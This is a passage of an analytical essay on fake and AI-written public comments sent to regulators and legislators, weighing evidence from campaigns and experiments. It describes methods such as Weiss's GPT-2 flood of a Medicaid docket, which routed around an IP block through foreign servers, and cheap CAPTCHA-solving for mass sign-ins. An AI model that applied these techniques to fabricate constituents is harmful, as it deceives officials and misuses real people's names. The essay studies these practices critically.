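Three denials out of five replies are too few to show that most of the comments were fake. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of denials runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The interval also assumes that the five people were a random sample of everyone whose name appeared, and people who reply to an agency's email probably aren't. Denials may be overrepresented because people who discover a stranger's letter in their name are keen to complain. They may instead be underrepresented because those people delete an email about a rule they have never heard of, while people who did write recognise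 the subject and answer.

If people who had not sent a letter were four times as likely to reply as people who had, three denials for every two confirmations would suggest that 27 percent of the letters were unauthorised. If people who had sent one were four times as likely to reply, the same ratio would suggest 86 percent. Without any assumption about the 167 people who did not reply, anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 letters could have been unauthorised.

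An earlier check of comments to the US Department of Labor is an example of a better response. InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017) describes a Wall Street Journal survey of people named on comments about the fiduciary rule, which covered financial advisers' duties.

| Rule | People asked | Replies | Denials | 95% interval for denials among replies | Denials among everyone asked |
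|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast heaters, 2025 | 172 | 5 | 3 | 15–95% | 2% |
| Labor Department fiduciary rule, 2017 | 345 | 50 | 20 | 26–55% | 6% |

The replies to the fiduciary survey could also be biased, but they make it unlikely that the denials were a few isolated mistakes. To get 200 replies at South Coast's response rate, staff would have to contact almost 6,900 people, about a third of the number of emails. The district told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

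Staff also noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick email address. Neither proves a lack of consent, because a platform may send everyone's letters from one address, and a template naming the wrong official would produce the misplaced thanks. The three denials are better evidence. If those people remembered correctly, the campaign included some unauthorised emails, but there could have been a few or thousands.

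### AI and the board's decision

Whether AI wrote any of the emails is even less clear. CiviClick calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and GovTech's headline describes the comments as AI-generated, but the article itself says the role of AI is not clear. Clevinger later told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of that denial.

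Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored article of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. That does not contradict the denial, because software can vary letters without a language model by shuffling prewritten phrases, as one 2017 campaign did. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises both an AI message generator and "auto-randomizing" messages. An investigator with access to the company's records could probably determine quickly whether the campaign used a language model, though the answer would make no difference to the three people who denied writing.

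The emails may well have affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly did, since an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an incentive to say so. The vote was also close enough for a modest influence to matter, because the rules would have passed if two of the seven members in the majority had voted the other way.

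But the board was under pressure from many directions:

- By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.
- SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write and testify. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported before the vote that a coalition including the company had already got the rules weakened and delayed.
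- Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in the region, had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about cost.

*Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces* (McLaughlin, 2025) reports that board members in the majority cited high costs for homeowners and a lack of electrical infrastructure. Klink's campaign and people at the meeting had both pressed these points, so the members' explanations don't separate the effect of 20,000 emails from that of a legal threat or a mayor's phone call.

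In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Twenty-two state and local elected officials later made a similar request, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release on CleanTechnica. Takemura reported in March that no formal investigation had begun, although the district was considering a secure comment portal and a more aggressive check of the emails.

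Some of the rules' supporters have built a search page where residents can look up their names. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* attributes most of the comments in its database to two bulk senders, CiviClick and the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies. The page may turn up more denials, but it cannot measure how common they are, because people who find a letter they remember sending have no reason to get in touch.

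### Emails about a pipeline and Bay Area air rules

CiviClick also worked on a campaign for a proposed gas pipeline in North Carolina. Takemura, citing a 2025 report by E&E News, recounts that two county commissioners there replied to emails that seemed to come from constituents. The constituents said they had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. They could have forgotten clicking on a form, but their unfamiliarity with the subject makes that less likely. Some of the emails were probably unauthorised, but the proportion cannot be estimated from this episode. There is also no evidence of who or what wrote the emails, or that they had any effect on the pipeline.

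In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used a different platform, Speak4, to send the regional air district's board emails calling for studies of the socio-economic impact of air rules. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026), another Sierra Club press release, says the law already required the district to carry out such studies.

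The emails went privately to board members, so residents could not find their names in a public docket. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities and the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. Reporters for the San Francisco Chronicle article *‘This was forged’* then contacted people named on them, and at least ten said they had not consented. One was Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, who said, "I never wrote the letter."

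If the ten are right, at least 12 percent of the 85 emails were unauthorised, even if the other 75 people all consented. The equivalent minimum at South Coast is 2 percent of the people contacted, so the Bay Area evidence on consent is stronger, even though the campaign was much smaller. The 85 emails may not be typical of any others the coalition sent.

Speak4 advertises AI features, but nobody has shown that AI wrote these emails. There is also little sign that the emails had an effect. The district's board was due to consider changes to its water heater rule on November 4, 2026, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Regulation 9 Rule 6*. The changes would delay the requirement for zero-emission home water heaters to January 2028 and exempt some low-income owners and properties with little space or electrical capacity. Concern about cost could explain these changes even without the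 emails.

Both sides of the Bay Area dispute also campaigned openly. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invited people to write in support of the rules and warned that their messages might enter the public record. VoterVoice's *Bay Area Air Quality Management District to Force Disclosure of Pricing* urged businesses to oppose an amendment that would require distributors to share customer lists. Readers of either page know which side they would be helping and roughly what would happen to their message.

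### Sign-ins on Washington State's tax on millionaires

The largest disputed count of 2026 came from Washington State's legislature, where people can register online as "pro" or "con" on a bill before a committee hearing without writing anything. The system relies on details people enter about themselves and a checkbox to confirm they are not a bot, according to KVI, a Seattle radio station.

Senate Bill 6346 would tax personal income above $1 million at 9.9 percent. On February 23, the day before a hearing in the House Finance Committee, the site listed more than 100,000 names against the bill and fewer than 10,000 as "pro" or "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*. Republicans called the bill the most unpopular in the state's history.

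The listed opponents included Victoria Hunt, a Democratic senator who had co-sponsored the bill. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that someone had signed her in twice. Adam Glickman, an official of a union that backed the tax, learned that someone had signed him in as an opponent at 4:32 one morning while he was asleep. Invest in Washington Now, an advocacy group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false "con" entries.

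These denials are unusually convincing because the people named had publicly taken the opposite side. False entries like these are also the easiest to find, because a senator's name stands out in a list of opponents. Someone less well known may never check whether their name was used.

Committee chair April Berg said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. A duplicate is not necessarily false, since two people can share a name and one person can click twice. Removing all 19,000 from the "con" side would still leave more than 80,000 opponents, over eight times the number of supporters. Duplicates therefore cannot account for the gap, though false entries under different names could.

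The blog post *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026) analysed all 123,289 sign-ins recorded by that evening. After setting aside names that appeared only at night, it counted about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. It also found a suspicious burst of 934 sign-ins on the supporters' side between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, with no name repeated. The post suggests that someone may have used a prepared list, perhaps with paid workers to get past the CAPTCHA. CAPTCHA-solving services charge $1 to $3 per 1,000 entries, so 934 would have cost less than $3.

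The burst is odd, but the tests behind this conclusion are weaker than they look. In the post's random sample of all pro-tax sign-ins, about 86 percent of the names also appeared during the day, compared with 14 percent of the names in the burst. But most people signed in by day, so a random sample would mostly contain daytime names. A real person who signed in once, at 2 a.m., would look just as suspicious. The post's estimate that the burst should contain about 60 repeated names was based on how often names recurred by day. Some of those daytime repeats probably came from one person signing in twice, which makes shared names look more common than they are.

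The count of genuine opponents has a similar weakness. It includes any name that appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., so false names entered at noon would be counted as genuine. Widespread opposition is still believable, since Washington voters have rejected income taxes ten times, according to the same post. After supporters of the tax blamed bots, followers of the Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* began posting "I’m not a bot. I signed in CON." A tally without false names would probably have shown a large majority against the bill among people who signed in, though the size of that majority is unknown.

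*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign against the tax as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. But sign-ins need only a name, a few details and a position, so a simple script or people typing from a list could have submitted them. GeekWire reports that many duplicates arrived within seconds of each other, which suggests some kind of automation but not a language model.

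The sign-ins did not persuade the committee. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* records that nine members recommended passing an amended version of the bill and five recommended rejecting it. The amendments may have answered some objections, but there is no evidence that false entries led to the amendments.

### Comments from the dead on retirement plans

In 2026 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the country's main workplace retirement accounts, to invest in private equity and other alternative assets. The department received over 47,000 comments, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026).

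Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments in favour of the rule, which found that some were in the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the people named, and in five cases someone said that they or a family member had not submitted the comment.

Five cases are not enough to call all 12,000 comments fake, as that headline nearly does. The supportive comments also lacked addresses and other personal details, so they are hard to check. A reporter who calls someone with a common name may reach the wrong person, who will truthfully deny writing the comment. The dead people's names are harder to explain innocently, because nobody can approve a comment on a rule proposed after their death.

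Bloomberg asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that supported the rule who had organised the comments, and none said they knew. Honest campaigns usually put their names on their form letters and like to take credit for the number of comments, so the fact that nobody admits to organising these is more suspicious than their repeated wording.

The repetition is no reason to suspect AI. The comments apparently followed five templates word for word, whereas a language model could have written thousands of different versions for a few dollars. Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) had reported in June that thousands of supportive comments mentioned the "democratization" of alternative assets. The phrase closely follows the title of the president's executive order on the subject, so whoever wrote the templates may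 have copied it from there.

The comments had not visibly affected the rule by the end of July, when the department was still close to finalising it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Labor Department’s Proposed 401(k) Rule Protects Private Equity, Not Retirees* (2026). They could not have made the proposal look popular even to an official who believed every supportive comment, because more than 30,000 comments opposed it, well over two for each one in support.

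## Whether officials can tell, and whether numbers move them

Fake comments can change a decision only if officials mistake them for real ones and care how many there are. Actual campaigns rarely show whether either condition was met. The Washington committee recommended the tax on millionaires even though sign-ins ran more than ten to one against it, while the South Coast board rejected its heater rules after receiving more than 20,000 hostile emails. Nobody knows how either body would have voted without the messages. Experiments give clearer answers because the researchers know which letters are fake and can choose at random who receives them.

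### Emails to 7,200 state legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators could recognise machine-written letters. Their Brookings article describes the method, and Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) adds some details.

1. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education.
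2. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue. It produced 100 new letters for each side.
3. They invented the senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census.
4. They phoned about 30 legislators' offices to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could send the letters at a pace that would not look like spam.
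5. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, four or five each. Students had written half of them and GPT-3 the other half.

Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the students' letters and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, out of about 16,200 of each, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap is too large to be chance, but it varied by issue. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, and GPT-3's was slightly higher on education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's rate was about four percentage points lower.

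Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, reasoning that a busy legislator would be unlikely to answer a robot. Some replies fit this well, such as one legislator's personal greeting and thanks to "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion. But another legislator told "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, that the name was confusing and asked for a meeting. If both count as replies, the measure includes at least one reader who had noticed something wrong.

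Silence is no easier to interpret. More than four in five letters of each kind went unanswered, and many offices probably lacked the time to answer. An intern may also send a stock answer to every letter about guns without considering who wrote it. A reply doesn't show that the office added the letter to its tally, let alone that the legislator reconsidered a vote.

A more basic limit is that Kreps and Kriner invented all the senders, including those of the students' letters. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3's prose was hard to tell from the students', but not whether offices can tell constituents from strangers. If some letters had come from real residents who gave their addresses, legislators might have answered those much more often.

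Some legislators did look for signs that a letter came from their district. When Kreps and Kriner told them about the experiment afterward, several explained why they had been suspicious. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, some ignored any message that did not identify the writer as a constituent, and some knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name was enough to make them doubt a letter. One, from a less affluent district, said constituents there "write like they talk", whereas the fake letters were too formal.

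A careful faker could avoid most of these mistakes by taking real names from a voter list and mentioning the right high school. The prose alone is a poor guide to whether a person or a machine wrote a letter. The New Republic printed the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3, but its labels were the reverse of those in Kreps and Kriner's own article.

### Newer models and more experienced readers

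GPT-3 is now more than six years old, and current models seldom make mistakes like describing Rebecca as a single father. Their letters would probably do better than GPT-3's with the same readers. But in 2020 hardly any legislator had seen text from a language model, and many now use one at work.

The legislator McCabe, in *Arguing with the Machine*, says that AI-written letters are easy to recognise. The signs include evenly balanced paragraphs, long numbered lists of demands, and statute numbers cited confidently for conclusions that don't follow. But McCabe can describe only the letters that were recognised as AI-written. If a constituent told a model to write three blunt sentences with a spelling mistake, McCabe may have answered without realising that AI wrote the letter.

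Practice seems to help. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one. But an article from the University of Michigan Alumni Association (2026) reports that most people don't stop to ask whether a machine wrote a personal message. An intern who uses a chatbot every day might spot a long AI-written letter, but a two-line email contains far fewer clues.

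Recognising AI-written text would not tell officials whether the sender is real. McCabe refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement. Applied strictly, that rule would reject a letter that a farmer drafted with a chatbot but accept a thousand human-written form letters sent under stolen names. Detection software cannot show whether a sender is real either, and an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that it sometimes misses AI text that imitates real authors.

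### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Agencies face a similar test with less information, because many commenters give no address. In October 2019 the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, flooded the docket with machine-written comments to see whether anyone would notice.

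Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that the comments came from the smallest version of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Weiss trained it on comments about similar requests from 17 other states, after replacing the names of their cities and governors with Boise and Idaho's Governor Little. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

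A program on an old laptop then pasted the fake comments into the government's web form, one at a time, over four days. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from the laptop's network address. Weiss sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt and was not blocked again. The fakes made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the site received. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them. The exercise cost less than $100, not counting the survey that followed.

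In a survey, Weiss paid online workers to say whether a person or a bot had written each comment they read. Of the 198 participants, 108 passed a screening test with obvious examples, and each of them then judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 fake comments and 50 others. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

| Who wrote the comment | Readers said a human | Readers said a bot |
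|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69% | 31% |
| Other commenters, presumably human | 67% | 33% |

The readers judged about two-thirds of comments to be human, whether a person or a bot had written them. The human comments they most often attributed to a bot included some that had stray brackets or confused Medicaid with Medicare.

These readers were not officials, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Agency staff know the subject and might notice a nonsensical claim, but those with thousands of comments to read may not spend much longer on each. Weiss had also thrown out about half of the comments before sending any, so the survey tested GPT-2 combined with human selection. This matters less now because current models rarely need that selection.

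One fake comment began "As a physician and health educator", and every reader who saw it thought a person had written it. Even if an agency never counts comments, a single one from an invented doctor can do harm by adding false evidence to the record. Federal officials must reject a Medicaid request that would not serve the programme's purposes, and Weiss notes that courts had already blocked approvals in three states after officials failed to consider comments with relevant evidence.

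### Duplicates that no longer look alike

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run into a different problem, which arises even when every commenter is real. In GAO's *Tax Regulations* (July 2026), IRS officials described two proposals from 2023 that drew unusually many comments. One, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, has 29,989 comments, and interest groups had given their members templates. The other, on reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, has 44,821, and some commenters said they had used AI.

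Staff can group copies of a template and read only one. But a language model words the same point differently for each person, so someone may have to read every comment to notice the repetition. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, and it helped with the digital assets proposal, but officials have used it on only about five proposals, partly because uploading the comments takes so long. They have no way to identify comments written with AI.

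IRS lawyers think the agency must consider each unique comment, even if a machine wrote it. Varied wording therefore takes up the agency's time, whether or not the number of comments influences anyone. Officials said the volume did not substantially delay either rule. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying and handling mass comments, including those written with AI.

### Comments are not votes

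Officials who cannot recognise a fake comment may still not be swayed by it if they judge comments by their arguments. US law encourages this approach by requiring federal agencies to answer significant comments, and IRS officials told GAO that their legal duties stay the same however many comments arrive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote, in a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *EPA's Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule*, that the comment process "is not a vote" and that the agency often learns more from one well-supported comment than from a thousand form letters.

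If agencies really work this way, sending them fake comments is mostly a waste of money, because an argument is equally strong whether it comes from one person or 10,000 invented ones. For *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, Balla and colleagues interviewed staff at several agencies and concluded that such comments were not a crisis for rulemaking. They also knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. They published this in April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

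But an official who has answered every comment that legally needs an answer may still have two lawful options and prefer the one that looks more popular. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from the EPA, which attracts more comment campaigns than most agencies.

### How the EPA responds

*Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA rules. The agency mentioned some of these campaigns in its written responses, but less often than other comments. The final rules generally did not include the changes the campaigns requested.

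Campaign comments give the agency little information it can use. They average 223 words, according to Prasad, and many say only that the writer values clean air. Brookings' *More than spam?*, a study of campaigns on EPA proposals from 2007 to 2014, found that 45 percent of industry campaigns and 25 percent of advocacy groups' campaigns referred to a specific part of the rule.

The same study shows why an unchanged rule is weak evidence that a campaign failed. In 57 percent of the campaigns, supporters asked the EPA to finalize the rule as proposed. If the agency then did so, the letters may have made it more committed to the rule or made no difference, and comparing the proposed and final rules cannot show which.

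In a newer audit, *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a language model to match about 70,000 comments to individual requirements in EPA proposals, such as deadlines and reporting duties. They checked samples of its work by hand. Of the 12,243 proposed requirements, 168 drew remarks from at least five commenters. The EPA revised 69 percent of those and 51.5 percent of the rest.

Much of that difference may come from some rules changing more than others, rather than from officials responding to numbers. A controversial rule may draw more comments and also be rewritten more for other reasons, such as a threatened lawsuit. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a margin of error from slightly lower odds to almost three times as high. Commenters had addressed so few requirements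 that at least 89 percent of all revisions must have been to ones that no matched comment mentioned.

Fan and Yao also checked whether opposition made revision more likely than support did. The EPA revised 62 percent of requirements with at least one opponent and 68 percent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that the agency does not simply add up preferences. The result fits that conclusion, but the test is weak. A requirement with 900 supporters and one opponent belongs to both groups, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when one side greatly outnumbers the other.

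About a third of the matched comments belonged to batches of nearly identical form letters. Counting each batch as one comment did not weaken the link between attention and revision, so the extra copies did not produce that link.

Other research suggests that agencies respond mainly to detailed requests, and not very often. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when a commenter wanted a different policy. Fan and Yao cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no corresponding change to the text. They also cite earlier work by Jason and Susan Yackee, who found that business commenters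 influenced final rules and other commenters did not. A company's lawyers can explain what a change of wording would cost, which most people who sign a form letter cannot.

### Totals as political cover

The EPA preferred one good comment to a thousand form letters, but agency leaders also used comment totals to seek political support. In 2011 an EPA official defended a clean air rule before a Republican-led House committee by citing "tremendous public support" and more than 800,000 favourable comments. About two-thirds of those comments came from mass campaigns, according to *More than spam?*.

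*More than spam?* could not determine whether campaigns changed any rules, but it suggests that large ones may draw the attention of lawmakers and journalists. They can also help a sponsor show its members that it is fighting for them. Neither effect requires persuading anyone at the agency, and neither did the political cover that the broadband industry sought in 2017.

### Legislators who hear from the wrong people

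Elected officials have no duty to answer arguments, and they have good reason to care how many voters are angry. A former congressman recalls in The New Republic that briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. Staff used to discount form letters and petitions, which were fairly easy to recognise. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, Neblo noted that congressional staff say their work is influenced by personalised messages, which language models have made easy to produce.

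Neblo estimates that only about one in seven adults contact their member of Congress in a year, after allowing for people who exaggerate their civic activity. Graduates are more likely than others to do so.

Legislators seem to misjudge their voters as a result. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, particularly Republican legislators. This may explain part of the mistake, though politicians may also assume that most people agree with them.

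Congressional staff make similar errors. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) had about 100 senior staff members estimate public opinion in their districts or states. Those who relied most on business and conservative groups for information had the most distorted estimates. In an experiment within the survey, staff considered letters from a large local company's employees more representative of constituents than letters from people described only as constituents, so fabricated letters may be more persuasive if they appear to come from employees.

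Neither study involved fake letters, but both suggest that officials can misread the public badly even when every message is genuine, because they don't correct for who writes. An office that can't correct for the known habits of its real correspondents is also unlikely to correct for fake letters, since it doesn't know how many there are.

### What happens when constituents get in touch

Field experiments show that contact can change legislators' votes. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents telephone a random selection of Michigan legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In an earlier experiment by Bergan (2009) in New Hampshire, emails from an advocacy campaign also substantially affected votes on smoke-free workplaces.

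These effects are large for such a cheap method, but they may not apply everywhere. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the 12-point estimate is imprecise. Many legislators had also probably made no firm promises on the issues in the two bills. A hundred calls about abortion would be unlikely to move a legislator who had campaigned on it for 20 years.

Better information about opinion can have a similar effect. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a state spending proposal and gave half the members of the state House the results for their districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, which suggests the others would have followed opinion more closely if they had known what it was.

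Legislators don't always want to know what their constituents think, though. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 US legislators free access to data on opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent looked, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' views. For the rest, letters and calls may remain a main source of information, partly because legislators don't have to look for them.

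No experiment here tests both whether officials can detect fake messages and whether such messages change their votes. Kreps and Kriner sent fake letters but did not measure votes, while Bergan and Cole measured votes after calls from real people. But a legislator who mistakes an invented constituent for a real one has no reason to respond differently, so undetected fake contact should have about the same effect as genuine contact.

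### Which officials are exposed

Legislators with large districts are most at risk of being misled by fake constituent messages. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and cannot know them all by name. A member of the New Hampshire House represents about 3,400 and may well wonder why nobody has heard of the Rebecca Johnson who sent an eloquent letter about guns. Both have reason to care how many constituents write to them, but the New Hampshire member has a much better chance of noticing that the numbers are false.

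Elected and appointed boards are vulnerable to automated campaigns when they deal with subjects that seldom attract attention. If an agenda item normally brings five letters, a few hundred look like a public outcry, and the members may have no earlier campaign to compare them with. Local councils also get small numbers, but a clerk who receives 60 objections to a bypass, each with a name and street address, can check them all in a day or two.

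The evidence that the number of comments influences the staff who write federal rules is weak. Fake comments can still waste their time and give them false information, but more form letters rarely seem to change a rule's text. Large totals are more likely to sway the political appointees above them, as well as the members of Congress and journalists who see only the total and know less than the staff about where the comments came from.

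## Invented supporters in online debate and in opinion polls

Citizens learn what other people think from conversation, news coverage, comments under articles, and polls. They rarely read regulatory dockets or legislators' mail reports. Someone who wants a view to look popular can therefore ignore officials and invent supporters where other citizens will see them.

### Why a majority is persuasive

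People often copy a majority when they are unsure or when finding out for themselves would take too much effort, and they do so more as the majority grows. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) call this rational because a larger group of independent people gives more reliable information than a smaller one.

Suppose a resident thinks there is an even chance that a bypass will increase traffic, and that each person commenting online is right about such things 60 percent of the time. If ten commenters independently predict more traffic, the chance that they are right is 0.6¹⁰/(0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or about 98 percent. If one person wrote all ten comments, the chance is only 60 percent. If that person would have written them regardless of whether the bypass would increase traffic, the resident should stay at 50 percent.

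Real commenters are never fully independent, since many of them have read the same leaflet, so a careful reader discounts even a genuine crowd.

An apparent majority may also affect who speaks. In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of them. The effect seems to be real but weak. Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between thinking others agree and being willing to speak up. A false majority might quieten a few people but is unlikely to silence a whole side.

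*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared Twitter users who had interacted with bots during the Extinction Rebellion climate protests with similar users who had not. After the contact, the protests' supporters and neutral users became more negative in tone, but they did not post less, and by one measure the supporters posted more.

### Government operations in South Korea and China

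Before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, officers of its National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens online, praising the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye, and attacking her opponents. Prosecutors attributed more than 1.2 million tweets to the agency, most of them software-generated copies of about 26,000 originals. The courts accepted far fewer as proven but still sent the agency's former director, Won Sei-hoon, to prison. Park won by about 3.5 percentage points, and nobody has shown how many votes the tweets changed, if any.

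In 2020, Franziska Keller and colleagues used a list of the accounts from the court case to study how they differed from those of real users. The accounts were hard to distinguish from genuine ones individually, but their coordination revealed them, for example when several posted the same message almost simultaneously.

A later South Korean case involved fake votes for comments more than fake comments. On Naver, the country's largest web portal, readers' votes helped decide which comments appeared first under a news article. A blogger known as Druking and his associates built a program that logged in to many accounts and voted automatically. A special prosecutor counted almost 100 million clicks made on about 1.4 million comments between late 2016 and early 2018. The governing party had asked the police to investigate suspicious votes for comments that criticised the government, and Druking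 turned out to be a party member. Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor close to President Moon Jae-in, received a two-year sentence for his part.

Druking's group could promote comments that real people had written, so it did not need to write its own. An experiment on a social news site suggests why this might work. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments a single false "up" vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote for such a comment, and its final rating was on average 25 percent higher. Most of the extra votes thus came from real people. But a higher rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the comment's subject.

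The Chinese government's operation is much larger and works differently. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that the office had commissioned or collected. The researchers used them to estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year nationwide. Nearly everyone who wrote the leaked posts was a government employee, apparently posting as part of their job.

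Most of these posts praised the country, its revolutionary history or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts when officials feared protests. Observers had assumed that the posts argued with the government's critics, but almost none did. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to change the subject. Such posts multiply voices because readers take officials for ordinary citizens, but they need not convince anyone that most people hold a particular view. The national total of posts is extrapolated from one district, so it is much less certain than the finding about their content.

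### What a few fake comments do to readers

Nobody knows what readers would have thought without the false posts, so neither country's operation shows how the posts affected them. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the effect of invented comments in 2014 with 393 Americans. Each participant read a blog post that either accepted or rejected the scientific evidence on climate change, followed by ten comments from invented readers who all took the same side. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers would agree with the post, and gave their own views on a scale from 1 to 5.

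| Blog post | Comments | Readers thought to agree with post | Own support for post | Own acceptance of climate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the science | Accept it | 64.7 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Accepts the science | Reject it | 48.1 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Rejects the science | Reject it | 63.5 | 3.46 | 2.99 |
| Rejects the science | Accept it | 47.8 | 3.10 | 3.19 |

Ten invented comments changed participants' estimate of other readers' agreement by about 16 in 100, and their own support for the post by about 0.4 points. The comments had no clear effect on beliefs about the climate across all participants. Such an effect appeared only among the 183 who spent a plausible amount of time reading the comments.

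Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that comments also changed beliefs indirectly, by changing how many readers seemed to agree. Their model implies that hostile comments under the scientific post lowered acceptance of climate science by 0.13 points. That estimate is shaky, because people who accept the science may assume that other readers do too. The measured difference in acceptance between the two groups who read that post was 0.01 points.

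Even two invented comments may be enough to influence some readers. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people. According to Euromaidan Press' *Pro-Kremlin disinformation is often able to influence people's opinions, research shows*, participants saw invented Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Under each story, two supposed readers doubted that Russia or its Syrian ally was responsible. The comments changed some participants' opinions and made them less certain. An abstract published by the University of Passau for a related paper by Zerback and Töpfl reports that a few such comments also biased readers' impressions of public opinion.

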